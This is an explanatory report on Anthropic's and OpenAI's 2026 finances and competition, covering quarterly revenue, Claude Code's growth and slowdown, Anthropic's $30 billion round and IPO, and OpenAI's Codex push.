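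Revenue for full quarters is a firmer basis for comparison than run-rate, which is extrapolated from a shorter period. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of $9 billion but had only about $4.6 billion in revenue for the year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
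| First | about $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Third | $17 billion | $10 billion |

OpenAI still had more revenue than Anthropic in the first quarter, when Claude Code drew the most attention, although Anthropic took in slightly more in those three months than in all of 2025. Anthropic's first-quarter figure is its nine-month total of $33.2 billion minus the second and third quarters. The Wall Street Journal obtained both companies' second-quarter results before they were public, and Anthropic's prospectus later confirmed its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion. In November, The Next Web reported OpenAI's $10 billion figure.

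OpenAI's sales to businesses were also growing. By August they made up more than half of its revenue, according to Sacra, whereas about three quarters of its 2025 revenue had come from ChatGPT.

### The summer slowdown

Huxiu's article appeared in August, after Claude Code's growth had stalled. It draws on several American sources that are not equally reliable. The quarterly revenue figures come from The Wall Street Journal's documents, and the figures for OpenAI's recent growth come from internal data obtained by CNBC. The figures for Claude Code's revenue are estimates by the data firm TickerTrends, although they look just as precise.

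TickerTrends used its own tracking data to estimate how Claude Code's run-rate revenue grew from the $2.5 billion that Anthropic announced in February. By this estimate, it passed $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June. It barely changed in July and stood at $15.1 billion on 10 August. Growth over the latest four weeks was 5.2%, compared with 20.8% for Codex.

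The Codex figure is much weaker evidence. OpenAI had published no revenue for Codex, so TickerTrends estimated OpenAI's business revenue and assumed that 45% of it came from Codex. Because that share is fixed, the Codex estimate grows exactly as fast as the estimate for all of OpenAI's business revenue. The 20.8% therefore can't show whether customers were choosing Codex in particular.

If the estimate for Claude Code is about right, the tool supplied 23% of Anthropic's revenue in August. That share had risen since February, even though Claude Code's growth had slowed. Huxiu suggests that Claude Code had already won over the programmers easiest to convert, and cites Anthropic research in which users averaged about 20 hours a week with it. People who use a tool for half the working week have limited room to use it more, unless they run several agents at once.

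Anthropic's overall revenue growth also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, about $5.4 billion compared with $6.9 billion in the second quarter. Price cuts and discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million, explain only a little of the slowdown. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

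In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown on the products, writing that people had disliked several of Anthropic's recent Opus models while OpenAI's new Astra had impressed them. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and he expected growth to recover in the last quarter. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). It had risen by only about $6 billion in August and September together, so growth did recover in the first month of the quarter, and Huxiu's explanation must be incomplete.

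Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, even though sales rose. The company attributed the change mainly to computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. The loss also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

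To secure cheaper capacity, Anthropic had made $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. It must pay for some of this even if it doesn't use it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its customers, though, can leave at any time. Amodei had told Fortune in December 2025, "I think I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center," but by the following autumn the company needed enormous data centres to keep its revenue growing.

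### Sales through cloud companies

Anthropic reports certain sales through cloud companies gross, counting the full amount the customer pays, while OpenAI reports some of its cloud sales net, counting only its own share. How much this distorts a comparison of their revenue depends on how much the cloud company keeps. If a customer pays $100 for a model through Microsoft's cloud, the gross figure is $100. The net figure is $80 if Microsoft keeps $20, but only $20 if Microsoft keeps $80. The developer's profit is the same under either method.

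Accounting rules allow either method, depending on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic considers itself the seller. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a person familiar with Anthropic's finances who estimated that counting net would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%. On the July figures, that would have reduced its lead over OpenAI from $25 billion to $19–21 billion.

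Converting OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's method makes a much bigger difference. In September, news reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Axios reported in October that this figure included partner sales in full, as Anthropic's does, and was $20 billion higher than OpenAI's usual measure. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $71 billion at the end of September. The companies were therefore almost level on a gross basis, but Anthropic led by roughly $14 billion to $17 billion on a net basis.

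The two methods could give such different results if OpenAI keeps a much smaller part of each partner sale than Anthropic does. In that case, gross revenue is the better guide to how much customers spend on each company's models, and net revenue to how much each company has left to pay its costs. A month later, Anthropic was probably ahead by either method, because it added its $10 billion in October while OpenAI's revenue hardly changed between the end of September and the end of November.

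## The funding round, from $10 billion to $30 billion

Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and disclosed Claude Code's $2.5 billion run rate in the same announcement. Five weeks earlier, the press had reported a round of $10 billion. The round tripled in size during the excitement over Claude Code, but the price of the existing shares did not change. A valuation of about $350 billion had been in the news since November, before Opus 4.5 came out.

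### From term sheet to announcement

On 7 January, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, not including the new money. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the American investment firm Coatue planned to lead the round. The report relied on unnamed sources, one of whom said the total might change. CNBC reported that Anthropic had signed a term sheet, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs Term Sheet for $10 Billion Raise*, and Anthropic declined to comment.

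A term sheet sets out the main terms of an investment, such as the price, the amount and the investors' rights. It usually doesn't oblige anyone to pay, because lawyers still have to draft the contracts and investors may want to check the company's accounts. So in early January, Anthropic had a price for the round but had not yet received the money.

By 27 January the expected sum had doubled. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic would raise about $20 billion and could secure the first $10 billion to $15 billion that day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Set to Raise About $20B in Fundraising Deal* (2026). Sequoia Capital, which had also invested in OpenAI, was joining the round. One investor told the Financial Times that interest was up to six times what Anthropic had originally expected, according to Fintool's *Anthropic Closes $10-15B Funding Round at $350B Valuation* (2026),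 an article written by an AI agent. Its title is misleading, because Anthropic kept raising money for another two weeks.

On 4 February, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the round could exceed $20 billion. Anthropic was also planning to let some employees sell shares at the same valuation or higher. This sale is separate from the round because the money goes to employees rather than the company.

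Anthropic confirmed the final figures on 12 February. GIC and Coatue led the round, with five other firms as co-leads. Anthropic said the $30 billion included "a portion" of the investment of up to $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced in November. The January reports had treated that money as separate from the $10 billion, so including it accounts for part of the increase. Since only a portion of the $15 billion was included, the other investors must have supplied more than $15 billion, compared with the $10 billion reported in January. Anthropic did not publish the split.

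### Pre-money and post-money

A pre-money valuation is the price a company and its investors agree on for the company before the new investment. The post-money valuation adds the cash the investors put in. Anthropic's pre-money valuation was $350 billion, and the $30 billion round brought its post-money valuation to $380 billion. If the round had stayed at $10 billion, the post-money valuation would have been $360 billion, and each existing share would have been worth the same.

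At that price, new investors got about 7.9% of Anthropic for $30 billion, whereas $10 billion would have bought 2.8%. Someone who owned 2% of the company before the round owned about 1.84% afterwards, still worth $7 billion.

The same distinction affects comparisons with September 2025, when Anthropic raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. Existing shareholders gained 91% on paper as the valuation rose from $183 billion to $350 billion. Using $380 billion instead gives a rise of 108%, but that counts the new investors' cash as growth in the value of the business.

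In September the valuation was about 37 times Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which had just passed $5 billion. The January price was 39 times the year-end run rate of $9 billion. By 12 February the run rate was $14 billion, and even the post-money valuation was only 27 times that. The February investors therefore paid less per dollar of revenue than the January reports had implied, because the run rate had risen by more than half while the price had not changed.

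Investors were still betting on rapid growth. At February's rate, Anthropic would have needed 27 years to bring in revenue equal to its $380 billion valuation. The company did not expect to break even until 2028, according to The Decoder's *Claude creator Anthropic reportedly hits $350 billion valuation*.

### Microsoft, Nvidia and circular deals

The arrangement with the two suppliers dates from 18 November 2025. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where Claude would run on Nvidia's chips (Anthropic, 2025). Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.

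Deals like this worried people because the same money can appear to create value several times. Suppose Microsoft invests $5 billion in Anthropic, which spends it all on Azure. Microsoft reports $5 billion in sales and owns a stake in a fast-growing company. Anthropic reports a successful funding round. If Microsoft then buys Nvidia chips to provide the computing, Nvidia's sales rise too. All three companies look healthier, though no outside customer has paid for anything. Semafor's *Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia expand funding wheel* (2025) counted the deal among many in which AI companies circulated money in ways that "may appear as value creation".

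Losses can also spread around the circle. If Anthropic's customers left, Microsoft would lose a buyer for its computing just as its stake in Anthropic lost value. PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, saw a similar danger in Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google, which were its largest shareholders and also its largest commercial partners. If either reduced its commitment, Anthropic would lose both revenue and funding.

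The sums in the November deal partly address the concern about circular funding. Anthropic had promised to spend $30 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia could invest at most $15 billion, so at least half the money had to come from elsewhere. By February, customers were paying Anthropic at a rate of $14 billion a year, and many of them, such as programmers paying $100 a month for Claude Code, sold nothing to the company.

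GIC and Coatue also led the round at the January price. Unlike the suppliers, they don't sell computing, so they couldn't recover part of the cost of overpaying for shares through sales to Anthropic. Their investment makes it less likely that the suppliers had inflated the valuation to win an order. Still, the $350 billion figure first appeared in reports of the suppliers' deal, and it may have become the starting point for everyone else's negotiations.

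Rising sales in 2026 greatly eased the worry that Anthropic would lack customers, but the company still depended on investors. Before the listing, PitchBook calculated that Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital without generating any free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) over its lifetime.

### Amodei on buying too much computing

Anthropic said the $30 billion would pay for research, products and infrastructure. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that week, Dario Amodei explained why he was not spending more on computing. Alberto Romero (2026), in *Weekly Top Picks #114*, recounts that Amodei was 90% confident that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within ten years, and gave roughly even odds that it would take only one to three. Patel asked why a company that believed this was not buying all the computing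 it could.

Amodei answered that Anthropic could not commit to $1 trillion of computing for 2027. If the forecast were wrong by even a year, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt."

A company has to order computing long before its customers pay for it. Suppose a company with a $14 billion run rate expects to grow tenfold in a year, to $140 billion, and orders $100 billion of computing for the year after. If it grows steadily but takes two years to get there, its run rate will be only about $44 billion when the computing bills start to come due. That leaves it short by $56 billion a year, before salaries, and a funding round as large as Anthropic's would cover little more than half of one year's shortfall.

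Ordering too little is also expensive, as Anthropic found in the third quarter, when it rented capacity at short notice and made a loss. By then it had become much bolder. Its listing papers described investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", as quoted in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026). Its commitments had reached about $900 billion, but less than a tenth of that fell due within twelve months, whereas the trillion that Amodei had ruled out was for a single year. His warning still applied, because Anthropic had to keep growing for years to pay for the rest.

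### How much the surge explains

The surge in January cannot explain Anthropic's $350 billion valuation. On 18 November, a source close to the Microsoft and Nvidia deal told CNBC that the deal had pushed the company's valuation to "the range of" $350 billion, according to Newsio's *Anthropic valued in range of $350 billion following investment deal* (2025). Anthropic released Opus 4.5 six days later, and the holiday enthusiasm began more than a month later. The source added that the terms of the next round were not final, so investors could have settled on a different valuation in January, but they chose the same one.

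Anthropic's revenue run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, or about 20% a month on average. At that pace it would have reached about $11.7 billion by 12 February. It actually reached $14 billion, so growth at the 2025 pace would account for a little more than half of the $5 billion increase since New Year. Claude Code's popularity probably explains much of the rest, but the February investors did not pay extra for it.

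The surge better explains the size of the round. The reported total doubled between 7 and 27 January, while Claude Code was spreading beyond programmers and Anthropic was launching Cowork. The lead investors differed in how much they emphasised coding. In Anthropic's announcement, Coatue's founder, Philippe Laffont, praised the company's "focus on agentic coding and enterprise-grade AI systems". The statement from GIC (2026) concentrated on business customers and mentioned Claude Code only once, as one of three ways companies start using Claude.

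Speculation was also growing that Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Eyes $10B Funding Round at $350B Valuation*. The prospect of an IPO attracts investors regardless of which product is popular, because they hope to buy shares beforehand and sell them to the public at a higher price.

Other AI companies also found it easy to raise money. Musk's xAI had just raised $20 billion at a valuation of more than $230 billion, without anything like Claude Code's viral month. According to PitchBook data cited by Fintool, AI companies received nearly two thirds of all venture capital in the first nine months of 2025. Kyle Stanford, who leads PitchBook's research on American venture capital, thought it "likely that the venture market is experiencing an AI bubble". Even Pichai, whose company owned part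 of Anthropic, had told the BBC in November that the boom had "elements of irrationality".

Claude Code's popularity therefore probably helped Anthropic raise more money, but had little effect on the valuation. It may also have reassured investors who would otherwise have thought $350 billion was too high. Nobody has published the offers that would settle this.

### OpenAI's larger round

OpenAI was worth more than Anthropic and was trying to raise more. Fintool put OpenAI's valuation in January at $500 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly seeking to raise $10B at $350B valuation* (2026) put it at $600 billion. Press reports agreed that OpenAI hoped for a valuation of about $750 billion in its next round, but their figures for how much it wanted to raise ranged from $50 billion to $100 billion.

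Anthropic's $30 billion round was then the second largest ever by a private company, after the $40 billion OpenAI raised in March 2025, according to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, about four times as much as Anthropic, which brought its valuation to $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* reported in February that Wall Street favoured Anthropic and Google because investors expected business customers to be more profitable than consumers. It cited data from Ramp, which handles business spending, showing that one in five Ramp customers paid for Anthropic's products, up from one in 25 a year earlier. But the investors who put money into OpenAI the following month evidently didn't think Anthropic had overtaken it. They valued OpenAI at more than twice as much as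 Anthropic and at about 34 times its run-rate revenue, compared with 27 times for Anthropic. OpenAI counts some cloud sales net, which raises its ratio a little.

### Valuations and listings later in 2026

Anthropic passed OpenAI at the end of May, when it raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The pre-money valuation was $900 billion, so the February investors' shares were worth roughly 2.4 times what they had paid. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for an IPO.

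Expectations for Anthropic's valuation then rose above what the stock market would pay. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August, six of the company's backers told the Financial Times they expected a $2 trillion listing in October. But by autumn, investors were questioning whether the returns on AI would justify the spending. On 5 November, the Nasdaq had its biggest one-day fall in 19 months after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections raised fears of tighter regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026). Five days later, Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share.

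The press gave two valuations for the top of that range, $1.02 trillion and $1.4 trillion, and both were correct. The lower figure counts only existing shares. The higher one, known as fully diluted, adds stock options and restricted shares, which usually go mostly to employees. *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gives both methods. Private funding rounds normally use the fully diluted count, so $1.4 trillion is the figure to compare with May's $965 billion.

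Demand was stronger than the range suggested. On 18 November Anthropic priced the shares at $83 and increased the number on sale to 980 million. The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion at a fully diluted valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares, Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported, so roughly $2 billion of the proceeds went to them.

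Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to a group that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several other chip companies. Suppliers thus provided about a quarter of the $107.3 billion total, which again raised the question of circular deals, now on a larger scale.

Anthropic's shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) evidently used the narrower count of shares, so its headline figure does not mean the company lost $200 billion in a day. On the fully diluted count, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion.

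| 2026 | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March | $852 billion | about $25 billion | 34 |
| Anthropic, May | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November (IPO price) | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |
| OpenAI, December (target) | $1.25 trillion | about $50 billion | 25 |

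Anthropic's valuation roughly quadrupled between February and the IPO, while its run-rate revenue grew almost sixfold. The February price looks cheap in hindsight because revenue grew so much, even though investors paid less for each dollar of it at the IPO.

OpenAI chose to wait before going public. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026), and Altman later ruled out 2026. In September OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Stan reported that Altman said in the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Less than two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI had lowered its targets to $20 billion and $1.25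 trillion because investors were less interested than it expected.

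## How OpenAI and Google responded

OpenAI and Google already had coding agents when Claude Code became famous, and each had far more users than Anthropic. Over the following months, OpenAI reorganised around coding and business customers. Google's response is harder to judge, partly because Google owned shares in Anthropic and sold it computing power.

### Codex in January 2026

OpenAI launched Codex in April 2025, two months after Claude Code came out. Codex was already gaining on Claude Code before OpenAI made its biggest changes. According to *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, an analysis published by Sacra (Asplund, 2026), Codex had 5% as many users as Claude Code in September 2025 and 40% as many by January 2026. Asplund also puts Codex's annualised revenue in January at $1 billion.

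OpenAI later released user numbers that allow a rough check. In early March it reported 1.6 million weekly Codex users, more than three times as many as before it released a new model on 5 February, which implies fewer than 530,000 at the start of the month. In June it reported 5 million, more than six times as many as when its desktop app came out on 2 February, which implies about 830,000. *Codex CLI 3 Million Users* (2026) gives about 670,000 for January. If Codex had 530,000 to 830,000 weekly users, and that was 40% of Claude Code's total, Claude Code had 1.3 million to 2.1 million.

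The revenue figure, about $83 million a month, is harder to check. OpenAI said that more than a million developers had used Codex in the month before the app's launch, so each would have brought in an average of up to $83 that month, about four times the price of ChatGPT Plus. That is possible if many had $200 plans or worked for companies that paid for extra use. But Codex came with every paid ChatGPT plan, and it is unclear how much of a subscriber's $20 to attribute to Codex rather than the chatbot. At best, the figure suggests that Codex was around half the size of Claude Code, whose run rate rose from at most about $1.25 billion at New Year to $2.5 billion in mid-February.

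Codex also grew quickly during Claude Code's viral weeks. Its overall usage doubled between mid-December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, and 2 February. Claude Code's weekly users doubled in the six weeks after New Year. The two growth rates may not be comparable because OpenAI did not explain how it measured usage.

Altman claimed that GPT-5.2 was the strongest model for complex work, and benchmark results provide some support for this. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2 scored 62.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its coding version scored 64.0%, compared with Anthropic's reported 59.3% for Opus 4.5. Each company chose its own test settings, so a lead of three to five percentage points is weak evidence. Still, these scores give little support to the idea that people preferred Claude Code because OpenAI's models could not do the work.

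### The desktop app

OpenAI announced a desktop app for Codex on 2 February. *Introducing the Codex app* described a gap between what the best models could do and how easily people could use them. The app ran only on Macs until a Windows version came out on 4 March.

The app is mainly for letting one person manage several agents, each working in its own thread on a separate copy of the code. On the hotel's booking site, for example, one agent could fix the bill while another redesigned the booking form, without overwriting each other's changes. The programmer would then review and combine their work. The app can also run tasks on a schedule, such as sorting new bug reports every morning, and it offers "skills", reusable packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs.

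To show how long Codex could work alone, OpenAI had it design and program a racing game with eight tracks. Codex used more than 7 million tokens and tested the game by playing it. OpenAI wrote that this took "just one initial user prompt", but explained in the same announcement that an automatic process kept Codex working by sending it generic follow-up requests, such as one to find missing features and add them.

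The offer that came with the app probably mattered more than the game. OpenAI doubled Codex's limits on all paid plans and, for a limited time, let people on the free and $8 plans use Codex too. A subscription that included Claude Code cost at least $20. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that month. If one in a thousand had tried Codex, that would have been about 900,000 people, more than Codex's entire weekly audience in January.

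Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* that more than a million people downloaded the Codex app in about a month. The number of tokens Codex processed each week grew fivefold, while the number of users roughly tripled. The average user was therefore using about two thirds more tokens than before, though part of that increase may reflect the higher limits.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6

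On 5 February, three days after the app's launch, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The announcements came minutes apart, according to The Biggish's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex tops benchmarks, claims it helped build itself*, which wrongly places them on a Wednesday. The table compares GPT-5.3-Codex with its predecessor, using scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026).

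| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing software in four programming languages | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks in the terminal | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Using ordinary desktop programs by sight | 38.2% | 64.7% |

OpenAI described the SWE-Bench Pro score as a new industry high, but GPT-5.3-Codex had barely improved on that test. It improved much more at operating a computer, going from solving fewer than two in five tasks on OSWorld to nearly two in three, where people score about 72%. Such an agent can fill in a spreadsheet or use an office program that has no typed commands. OpenAI was moving towards the work that Anthropic had targeted with Cowork three weeks earlier.

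Opus 4.6 scored about 65% on Terminal-Bench, well behind GPT-5.3-Codex, The Biggish reports. On the same day, Anthropic announced top scores on tests of difficult questions across many academic subjects, office work and finding information on the web, according to Fast Company Middle East. Each company therefore led on the tests it chose to emphasise. Fast Company Middle East also noted that little data compared Codex and Claude Code directly.

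OpenAI also called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Its staff had used early versions to find faults in the training run, manage the model's deployment and analyse test results. Some headlines reported this as "Codex built itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement, since other software companies were using AI for similar jobs. Anthropic had made a similar claim about Claude Code writing Cowork.

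At first, only people with paid ChatGPT plans could use the new model. OpenAI held back API access while it worked on safeguards, because this was the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its safety rules. Companies that build products on a model, such as Cursor, had to wait. Customers like these supplied much of Anthropic's revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic both bought advertisements for the Super Bowl on 8 February, each trying to reach the other's customers. OpenAI, whose revenue came mostly from individual ChatGPT subscribers, advertised Codex, its tool for programmers. Anthropic, which sold mainly to businesses, appealed to consumers by mocking the ads coming to ChatGPT. Claude's subscriptions were already rising before the game, and Codex had a new app and a new model that week, so the growth figures can't isolate the effect of either campaign.

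### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

OpenAI had spent 2025 on a wide range of products, including the video generator Sora, a web browser called Atlas, shopping features for ChatGPT and a new hardware device. Altman compared this approach to "betting on a series of startups". Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that current and former employees described a confusing period in which computing power moved unpredictably between teams.

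In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call". She said the company was acting "as if it's a code red" and cancelled what she called side quests. Altman's code red in December had been about Google and the chatbot, and he had been willing to delay work on agents. By March, OpenAI was mainly worried about Anthropic and had made agents its priority.

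Data on business spending help explain the alarm. Kahn reports that in the year to February, Anthropic's share of AI chatbot invoices among customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, rose from just over 10% to more than 60%, while OpenAI's fell from almost 90% to about 35%. These figures cover only Ramp's customers, not the whole market.

Sora was the most prominent product OpenAI cut. Asplund reports that OpenAI shut down both the app and the API for generating video, which had been costing $15 million a day. At that rate, a year would cost about $5.5 billion, or about a sixth of OpenAI's total spending in 2025. OpenAI reassigned the chips Sora had been using to coding and business products.

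Alberto Romero offers another explanation in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race*. He thinks OpenAI was less concerned about Anthropic's revenue than about signs that Claude was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps a company build a better one, rivals may never catch up. Romero's theory is plausible because Altman had called AI coding tools "probably the most likely path to AGI", meaning AI as capable as people at everything. But Simo spoke about business customers, and either motive would have led OpenAI to make the same cuts.

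Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, told Kahn in late February that his small team had avoided distractions from the start and was "firing on all cylinders". He planned to make Codex OpenAI's standard agent for all kinds of office work, and said of its design that "there's very little that is specific to coding". Anthropic had also concluded, from watching its customers, that a coding agent could be used for other work. OpenAI also hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the independent agent OpenClaw. Sottiaux called OpenClaw "a magical experience" but warned that not everyone should run it unchecked on their computer.

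On 16 April OpenAI let Codex work in the background on a user's computer, clicking and typing with its own cursor. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) described Claude Code as the leader among most businesses. OpenAI also set up Codex Labs that month to help large consulting and technology firms introduce Codex to thousands of engineering departments. By then businesses provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, according to its *Next phase of enterprise AI*, and the company expected them to provide half by the end of the year. Their share passed half by August.

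### Crowded models and spare capacity

Asplund compares the competition between Anthropic and OpenAI to the fortunes of nightclubs. The company with the best model attracts a crowd but has too few chips to serve everyone, so the model becomes slow or unreliable and usage limits tighten. Annoyed programmers then go to the other company, which has spare capacity. In this account, Opus 4.6 was so popular that Anthropic could not keep up, and developers moved back to OpenAI when GPT-5.5 took the lead on the main coding benchmarks in the spring.

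The complaints about Claude's limits fit this pattern, but "moved back" suggests that Claude Code was losing business when its revenue was still rising fast. TickerTrends estimates that its run rate grew from $6 billion to $10 billion in April. Codex must have grown mostly by attracting new users, or people who paid for both tools, rather than by taking users from Claude Code.

The theory does help explain how OpenAI competed. OpenAI had arranged for enormous amounts of computing power, including through contracts that Asplund puts at $300 billion with Oracle and $138 billion with Amazon. While Anthropic was rationing its most popular product, OpenAI could allow generous use of Codex.

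### From 3 million users to 20 million

On 8 April, Altman announced that Codex had reached 3 million weekly users (Business Today, *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users*, 2026). To celebrate, OpenAI reset everyone's usage limits, and Altman promised to do so again for every additional million users, up to 10 million. The table shows how the published count grew.

| 2026 | Weekly users | Products counted |
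|---|---|---|
| January | about 670,000 | Codex |
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex |
| 8 April | 3 million | Codex |
| Second half of April | more than 4 million | Codex |
| 2 June | more than 5 million | Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| August | 20 million | OpenAI's coding and work agents |

On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, a counterpart to Codex for office tasks. It divides a request into steps and can spend hours producing spreadsheets, presentations and reports. From the 6 million milestone onwards, OpenAI counted ChatGPT Work and Codex users together. The 20 million users could therefore include people who used only ChatGPT Work, although headlines often attributed the whole number to Codex.

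The user count grew much faster once its definition changed. Codex took about six weeks to go from 5 million users to 6 million. The combined count then rose by 4 million in nine days and doubled within a month. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at about the same time, and its agents' usage rose by about two and a half times in the following week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The new model, the new product and easier access through ChatGPT could all have contributed to the growth. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the additional users were programmers.

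A usage reset restores an allowance before it is due. A subscriber who has used 80% of a weekly allowance when OpenAI announces a reset gets the full amount back, and can do up to 180% of a normal week's work for the same fee. In July, at 6 million users, OpenAI also suspended the five-hour limit on the Plus, Business and Pro plans, and at 7 million it gave users a reset they could save for later, according to the Chinese technology publication 字母榜 in *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). 字母榜 compared the resets to a continuous sale of computing power.

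Resets are more likely to raise token use than the number of weekly users, which they can't directly increase because each person is counted only once a week. They could still attract users indirectly, by giving existing users a reason to talk about each milestone and by offering heavy Claude Code users an alternative when they hit its limits. OpenAI introduced the July resets alongside GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work, so the separate effect of the resets is unknown.

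Codex was spreading beyond programmers even before OpenAI combined the counts. In June about 20% of its 5 million users were analysts, marketers, researchers and other office workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Huxiu points out that a fair comparison with the 20 million would have to add Cowork's users to Claude Code's. It might also have to include users of Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June to bring its agents to customer service, data analysis and other teams.

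*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) used OpenAI's internal data to study what people did with Codex. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year, and more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, though it may still be small. OpenAI employees and paid contractors worked on the study, and the company reviewed it. But the data cover what people asked Codex to do, so they are more informative than a count of people who opened the program.

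Many companies still preferred Claude Code. At Workato, an automation software company, Claude Code accounted for 80% of AI coding use in July and Codex for 20%, according to The Information, as cited by Huxiu. TickerTrends estimated that the ratio of Claude Code's revenue to Codex's fell from 2.4 to 1.7 in five weeks that summer, though its Codex figure was largely guesswork. At a staff meeting on 29 July, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had been trying to catch up with Anthropic, Quartz (2026) reported.

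### Claude Code staff who joined OpenAI

OpenAI recruited Cat Wu, who had led product work on Claude Code and Cowork. She announced on 4 November that she was leaving Anthropic, and the next day that she would manage OpenAI's core products alongside Sottiaux. According to *Anthropic Claude Code一姐離職 過檔OpenAI* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, Wu started using Claude Code when it was a small internal tool. She spent dozens of hours guiding it through a programming job without writing any code by hand, and the result persuaded her to join the team.

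She was the third prominent employee to leave in less than two weeks, just before Anthropic's IPO. The others were Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version, and Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who had explained the OpenCode restriction in January. Shihipar announced on 26 November that he too had joined OpenAI, as 云头条's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026) reported.

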